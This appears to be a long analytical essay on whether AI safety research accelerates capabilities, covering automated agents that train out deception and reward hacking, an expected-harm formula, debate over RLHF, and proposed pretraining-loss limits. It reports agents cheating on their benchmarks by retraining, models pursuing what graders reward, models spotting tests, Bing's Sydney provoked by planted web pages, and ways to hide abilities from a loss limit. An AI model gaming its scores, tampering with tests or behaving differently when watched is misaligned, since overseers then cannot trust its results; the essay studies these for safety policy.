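Users have noticed other gaps that test scores can miss. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. These are impressions, but they fit what we would expect if training improved a model's competence at its rewarded tasks faster than its judgement about what people intend.

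### Fixing failures while holding capability steady

Researchers can test one model before and after a change instead of comparing different models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

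On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. The agents had three to five benchmarks per failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 64% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 25% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.64 × 0.25), or 40%. If it achieves 64% on one and nothing on the other, the mean is zero, so the agents could not score well by perfecting one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

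The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so they mostly built training data from the small model's own outputs. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of the longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke it. When the agents worked toward only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

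For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea both passed the capability checks and improved the score. But the researchers never saw their results and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so its success was partly luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can cheaply find promising methods for people to refine. Starting new agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

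Chen and colleagues also tested whether gains in safety had reduced competence. They rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. They counted a drop as clear only if the 95% interval for the new score lay entirely below the interval for the old one. With 200 test prompts and a score near 70%, each interval extends more than 6 points either way, so a method could lower the score by up to about 13 points and still pass.

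Scores for following instructions fell with all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Each fall could be chance on its own, but if the methods had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand tries. Some of the runs started from the same model, so this calculation overstates the evidence, though the loss is probably real. Knowledge scores mostly held steady or rose.

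These methods made models behave better on safety tests and, if anything, slightly reduced their competence, which doesn't fit the complaint that such work is "just capabilities". But the agents improved whatever the benchmarks rewarded, which is consistent with the argument's first two premises. The two questions for judging a technique are whether it adds unrelated ability and whether it would also serve an opposite target. The search adds little unrelated ability, but someone could reverse the scores and use the agents to produce a more deceptive model.

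In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's score in a behavioural audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%, using only about 2,400 examples. This result is more encouraging than that of the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, whose best idea gave no clear gain in Anthropic's production system. But the early version had already had some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was working to raise the same score that was used to judge its success.

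A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to hide, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the tests.

The agents need a benchmark to work toward, so they can't fix a failure that nobody has learned to measure. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies train their most capable agents. Better test scores alone can't show whether a model that lies less in tests has learned a better goal or a narrower habit that later training will erase.

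### A simple model of expected harm

Even perfect measurements would leave the problem of weighing a gain in safety against a gain in competence. The following formula is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented:

H = q × D + (1 − q) × A

H is the expected harm from a system, q is the chance that it has an unsafe goal, D is the damage it does if so, and A is the harm from ordinary mistakes if its goal is sound. Greater competence usually raises D and lowers A, because a more capable system pursues any goal more effectively and makes fewer errors.

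| Case | q | D | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technique | 10% | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| Safer goals, more damage if they are unsafe | 8% | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.166 |
| The same, with fewer mistakes | 8% | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.138 |
| Fewer mistakes and more damage, but goals no safer | 10% | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.168 |
| Safer goals, competence unchanged | 8% | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.126 |

In the second case, unsafe goals are rarer, but the first term still rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Because the damage grows by half, q, the chance of an unsafe goal, would have to fall by a third, to 6.7%, to bring the term back to 0.10. In the third case, the harm from mistakes drops enough to reduce the total from 0.145 to 0.138.

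That result depends mainly on how bad an unsafe goal is compared with ordinary mistakes. D starts at 20 times A here, but if it started at more than about 27 times A and everything changed in the same proportions, total harm would rise. People who agree on every benchmark result could therefore still disagree about the technique. Someone who thinks a powerful AI with the wrong goal could kill millions of people would put the ratio far higher and care little about fewer everyday errors, while someone who doubts this would put it lower and welcome the more competent system.

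Benchmarks are more useful for estimating D and A than q. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that more capable models hold fewer misconceptions, which should lower A, and have more knowledge useful for making weapons, which should raise D. But there is no established way to convert a deception score into the chance that a model has an unsafe goal. The last row, where safety improves and competence stays the same, is the easiest to judge, because H falls whatever the ratio, as long as an unsafe goal does more harm than ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues' methods resemble that case if the better test scores they produce reflect better goals.

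The formula leaves out misuse, one of the three routes to harm. Suppose people with bad aims control 2% of the systems that have no unsafe goals of their own, and use them to do damage D. This adds 0.018 to the harm in the first case and about 0.028 in the third, enough to reverse the result. The formula also assumes that people use the better system no more than the old one. If they used it three times as much, its mistakes would do 0.06 of harm instead of 0.02. H also counts only harm, so it ignores the patients a better medical system would cure.

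It also treats each system on its own, although a technique that works may speed up the development of the next one. In the third case, the technique reduces expected damage by less than 0.007. If faster development added a 1% chance that somebody deployed a system capable of damage 1 before its safeguards were ready, the extra 0.01 would more than cancel that reduction. Faster progress could also bring better safeguards sooner, so the size of this effect depends on whether the technique speeds up the development of new systems more than the development of their safeguards.

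## What to research, publish and limit

RLHF is the obvious test case for whether safety research speeds up AI too much, because it began partly as safety research and was later used to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and for part of that time led the team applying it to language models. He published a defence of that work in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

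### The case for having developed RLHF

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistants, to judge a model's actions by their expected consequences and train it to do what they rate highly. He expects simple versions of this to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to respond. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to took no interest in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would turn to them. Debate and recursive reward modelling also build directly on that method.

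Later research partly supports Christiano. Google DeepMind's debate training and the experiments in which cheating on tests spread to other misconduct both needed a working way to train language models with reinforcement learning. But Christiano admits that he misjudged the timing. He expected debate to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods that suit small models. He finds this the most compelling argument that his work did not have much impact.

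The usual complaint about RLHF is that it makes AI more useful and profitable, which brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more with time, but thought other people would certainly have developed it by then. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

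He also argued that holding back would lead to a sudden jump later, because people would go on underestimating models that nobody had trained to be useful and then discover their mistake all at once. Spending on AI would start from a lower level and could then grow faster. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he wants that period to be long. One commenter asked whether it would be even better if everyone discovered what the models could do and decided not to rush, whereas Christiano's argument assumes that they would rush.

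### What ChatGPT was worth

Another commenter was baffled by the claim that RLHF was commercially minor, given ChatGPT's recent success, and guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. When Christiano asked for the arithmetic, the commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, assumed that it varies by about half from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to products taking off. On those figures, products would account for $50 billion to $125 billion of investment, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that.

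Christiano was willing to accept the figure once he saw how broadly the commenter defined investment. He estimated that an increase of 2% to 5% would bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks, expecting the new money to go more directly into building human-level AI and expecting Google and Microsoft to race each other.

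Christiano and the commenter disagreed more sharply about RLHF's share of this. The commenter gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded because it was easy to use and few people had noticed how good language models had become. His estimate of a few days covers only his own work up to 2020, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

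Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, apparently reached the public without RLHF and behaved so erratically that one commenter called it economically unviable. But others suspected that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself much more than earlier models that also lacked RLHF. It could also search the web, and some users planted pages to provoke it.

Later evidence supports the commenter on one point, that post-training was important. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how good its models were straight after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through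 a problem at length before answering. But much of that post-training used rewards from checkable answers rather than human preferences, and Christiano had expected RLHF to grow in importance. We also can't tell from the figures how much later OpenAI or its rivals would have made the same progress without his team.

### Whether someone else would do it anyway

Christiano's low estimate relies on replaceability, the idea that if one researcher doesn't do something, another soon will. A critic in the comments answered that if this is true, Christiano's work made no difference, and if it is false, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, makes a difference. By the critic's reasoning, building bigger language models would be harmless too, because someone else would have built them.

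That reply also limits how far a team can excuse its work by saying that someone else would have done it. Suppose a safety team develops a technique six months before anyone else would have. The world then gets six extra months of both its benefits and its harms. If someone else would have developed it only a month later, both shrink to a sixth, but a technique that did more harm than good still does more harm than good. Replaceability can make a decision less important, but it can't make a bad project good unless the team does the work better than its replacement would have. Christiano claims this to some extent, saying that his team pushed the field towards something cleaner than the alternatives, with a reward that developers could adjust. However, developers can adjust such a reward towards any target, not only safety.

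According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely, so following saves them about seven months. Published research accounts for only part of that, because Chinese companies also train on American models' outputs, copy proven ways to save computing power, and steal. The estimate suggests that competitors would get there anyway, but months later. A few months would matter a great deal to a company that hopes to use a short lead to hand safety research over to AI carefully.

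One person's refusal can also influence what others do. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, the AI researcher David Krueger warns that the replaceability argument, that someone else would do the work anyway, suddenly stops applying at tipping points where individual choices start to shape the field's norms. These points come at different times for different kinds of research, so nobody can be sure from past experience that a refusal would be futile.

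Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers some evidence that companies copy each other's restraint. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes the tactic but suspects that some recruits name a practice to please their new employer. He also objects that Anthropic is setting an example of racing to build superintelligence. Amodei has an interest in the story, and it is about practices that help a company hire, so it is weaker evidence that rivals would give up a technique that improves their products.

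### Keeping AI to tasks people can judge

The usual example of an AI that would need scalable oversight is an "AI CEO", which would run a company in ways its owners could not follow. Krueger thinks nobody should try to build one. He wants developers to train AI for simpler tasks that people feel able to judge, either unaided or with conventional tools, and wants broad agreement against anything more ambitious. If that agreement held, few people would need help judging AI, and research on providing it would mostly make AI more capable. His main objection to scalable oversight is still that it lacks a base case, meaning a first assistant that people know is safe.

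In the longest reply to his post, a commenter argues that the danger comes from the existence of models clever enough to be CEOs, whether or not anyone gives them the job. If companies kept making models cleverer but trained them only on tasks scored by real-world outcomes, they would get systems very good at predicting and manipulating whatever the score measured. Even if companies never trained the models to act, anyone who later fine-tuned one could cause a catastrophe. The commenter therefore asks companies to stop building such large models, but finds it plausible that making a model of fixed size more useful would reduce the risk of deception, since a less capable model could then do the same work.

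The password experiments make the worry about fine-tuning more credible, because a single demonstration often unlocked most of a model's hidden ability. Krueger answered that the two requests are compatible, since a world worried enough to agree to one would probably agree to the other. He also thought the training method matters a great deal, and that developers might not get agents for a long time without reinforcement learning or something like it. Another commenter pointed out that someone could turn even a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers.

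The history of OpenAI's models partly supports both sides. For almost three years, post-training made them far more capable while pretraining barely improved, as Krueger's emphasis on training methods would suggest. But the models that began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026 came after a sharp improvement in pretraining. Companies have adopted neither norm, since they use reinforcement learning to train agents on long tasks and have resumed improving the base models.

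### Rules for choosing research

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that helped produce the safetywashing study, has a strict rule against pursuing safety gains that come from making models more capable in general. The argument for such a rule is that companies will do that work anyway. A commenter under Krueger's post predicts that capabilities researchers will "relentlessly maximize vanilla accuracy" without any help. Christiano also argued that others would do the work anyway, but he used the point to excuse the research's side effects, not to argue against doing it. The commenter would make an exception for narrow work, such as helping people supervise an AI system's effect on human wellbeing.

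This rule allows alignment pretraining, because it slightly lowered general test scores, but not debate training that makes a model better at mathematics. However, researchers often don't learn which kind of project they have until they finish it. Krueger's modest goal of getting AI to do simple things safely may also break the rule, since he thinks it will require models that learn more from less feedback. One person replied to him that safety research with no effect on capability tends to have little connection to machine learning, and recommended planning for some side effects instead of trying to avoid them entirely.

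Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thinks that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems well and research badly. Interpretability lets people inspect a model's reasoning, and also lets them steer the model into performing better. AI critics that catch errors can clean up training data, and in one study they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Researchers also disagree about which dangers are likely, so they can't agree on which side effects are bad. Ngo suggests choosing research by what it studies. He prefers work on the worst a model might do over work on its average performance, and work on how models think over work on how they behave. This gives a grid, with his own examples:

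| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Making models bigger | RLHF | Robustness to attack |
| Science of behaviour | Science of training methods | Scalable oversight | AI control (safeguards against a model that resists them) |
| Science of thinking | Finding human concepts inside a model | Working out a model's internal mechanisms | Mathematical theory of agents |

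Ngo calls work near the bottom right alignment research and work near the top left capabilities research. RLHF and scalable oversight fall between the two, which fits the mixed evidence about them better than calling them "just capabilities".

Researchers can apply Ngo's criteria before they have any results, which is an advantage over the Center's rule. But studying how models think hasn't yet produced the results he hopes for. In the audits of models with hidden behaviours, the best tool didn't use the model's internals. Goodfire's probes, which do, were soon used as a training reward that takes little compute. Ngo expects progress to be slow at first. He compares today's researchers to the early scientists who watched animals in the wild, whose methods looked unrigorous until they had collected enough examples of tool use and power struggles to change the field.

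Neither approach accounts for who could use the result, although a dictator could use both alignment pretraining and interpretability audits for his own ends. Christiano judges a project by asking for an argument that it addresses an important failure. He favours, for example, work on cases where a model has information it doesn't report. He also favours building small examples of deception to study, but a critic replied that an agent able to plan a real betrayal would need abilities that are dangerous in themselves. Someone applying Christiano's test would have to weigh that risk separately for each project.

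### When to publish

Whether publishing a method helps careful developers more than careless ones depends partly on the effort it takes and its effect on performance. Rubric dropout takes one line of code and raises scores, so a developer who cares only about performance will adopt it as readily as one who worries about reward hacking. MONA can stop an agent from learning its highest-reward plans, so a careless developer will probably ignore it, and if he does adopt it, everyone else benefits. Researchers can therefore publish burdensome safeguards with less hesitation than easy improvements. Publishing a safeguard also lets regulators require it, which they can't do if only one company knows about it.

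Warnings are usually worth publishing. A developer who learns that cheating on tests can spread to wider misconduct has reason to fix the tests, but doesn't learn how to build a more capable model. A fraudster could also use the warning to keep his own model dependable, but he would gain more from a better verifier.

The effect of publishing a technique that raises performance also depends on which company is ahead. If the most careful company is ahead, publishing may narrow its lead and leave it less time to work on safety. If it is behind, a rival's paper may help it catch up. Secrecy protects only part of a lead, because rivals also study released products and, as ChinaTalk notes, ideas spread through parties in San Francisco.

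A company can sometimes publish a result without the method. When OpenAI tested how dangerous its open model could become, it described the retraining only in outline. In November 2026 it published its pretraining figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The figures may encourage rivals to hurry, but they don't reveal the methods OpenAI used.

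### Limits that exempt safety work

A company could also restrict how it uses AI to develop more capable AI. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

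Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. The objection is especially strong for the techniques discussed here, because a team could spend the 14 days improving a verifier to catch deception and end up with a better reward for training the next model. The rule may still do some good, because it should at least stop work that nobody could plausibly call safety research, and two weeks is long enough to run some tests on a new model.

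### A limit based on predicting text

A limit on some measured property of the model avoids having to classify research. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Pachocki supplied the yardstick, which is how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Researchers call the measure pretraining loss or log-perplexity:

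loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen before, and p is the probability it gave to each actual next token. If it gave three tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, the loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3, or 0.80. Better predictions give a lower loss, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI published losses measured on its own internal code. GPT-3.5's was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91. When the company moved to a model at about 0.76, it began getting groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests, which would make audits less informative. He wants companies to agree not to go below a set loss until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a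 successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

This measure is attractive because it has kept its meaning while ordinary benchmarks have gone out of date. It also doesn't depend on whether people or AI systems did the research, which matters if AI soon finds much better ways to pretrain models. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

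### What such a limit would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. The main one is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that the research group Epoch AI developed.

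| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with almost the same loss.

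The limit does not cover nearly all of the techniques discussed here, because they are applied after OpenAI measures the pretraining loss. A more accurate reward, a better critic or a few good demonstrations changes how a model uses its pretraining without changing that loss. The same is true of extra computation while the model is answering, such as the 64 checks that DeepSeek's system ran on each proof. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing the loss. He regards later training mainly as a way to bring out what the model learned in pretraining.

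If he is right, a limit on pretraining would eventually hold back all other progress, because developers would run out of hidden ability to elicit. If reinforcement learning also teaches new abilities, or if today's models already have enough hidden ability, progress could continue for a long time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. Those researchers could then probably build still more capable systems despite the limit.

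Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to make companies rely more on reinforcement learning, and flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave more widely. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated tests found less misalignment in models with more pretraining. Scores fell from 3.19 for the small model Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large model Fable 5.2. If that pattern is real, a company that stopped improving pretraining and made up for it with reinforcement learning might end up with an equally capable but worse-behaved model. But Kaplan warns that models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes such scores harder to interpret.

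A limit would also make research on rewards and oversight more commercially valuable, since companies would have fewer other ways to improve their products. More of safety researchers' results on verifiers would go straight into more capable models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another worry from Anthropic's reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods to use later.

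### Gaming and sudden jumps

Larsen and colleagues describe a crude way to cheat, in which a model never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler cheat would be hard to spot from the score. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and a company trains its model to give those tokens a probability of one in ten billion. That adds about 0.023 to the loss, almost as much as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and a little more training could undo it. Larsen and colleagues want outside auditors to read companies' training code and try to elicit abilities the companies have hidden.

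They also worry that unused methods could build up and then cause a sudden jump in capabilities, as Christiano feared would happen if RLHF were held back. Suppose AI improves by one step a month, and companies agree to stay at today's level for six months but keep finding better methods. When the limit ends, they advance three steps a month until they return to the old path in month nine. The third step arrives in month seven instead of month three, and the sixth in month eight instead of month six. People gain time before each step, but have only about ten days to study it before the next one, instead of a month.

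Christiano would consider that a serious loss, because he expects the best safety work to come from studying systems that are nearly dangerous. Larsen and colleagues give more weight to the time gained beforehand, which people could also use to improve security and prepare society. They point out that companies might keep the limit permanently or relax it only gradually, so the jump might never come. And because OpenAI's proposal allows post-training to continue, somewhat less unused progress would build up than under a limit on all capabilities. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal as it stands, but would prefer one that also limited research on better pretraining methods.

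According to IT之家, Kaplan instead proposes combining several measures. Companies would test finished models on broad benchmarks and on their ability to evade monitoring, track how much AI is speeding up research, and let outside auditors work on site. They would also wait before using a new model to build its successor. Benchmarks of finished models would capture the gains that made o3 better than GPT-4o. But they measure only the capabilities a developer has already elicited, so anyone who can train the model after the test could still take it past the limit.
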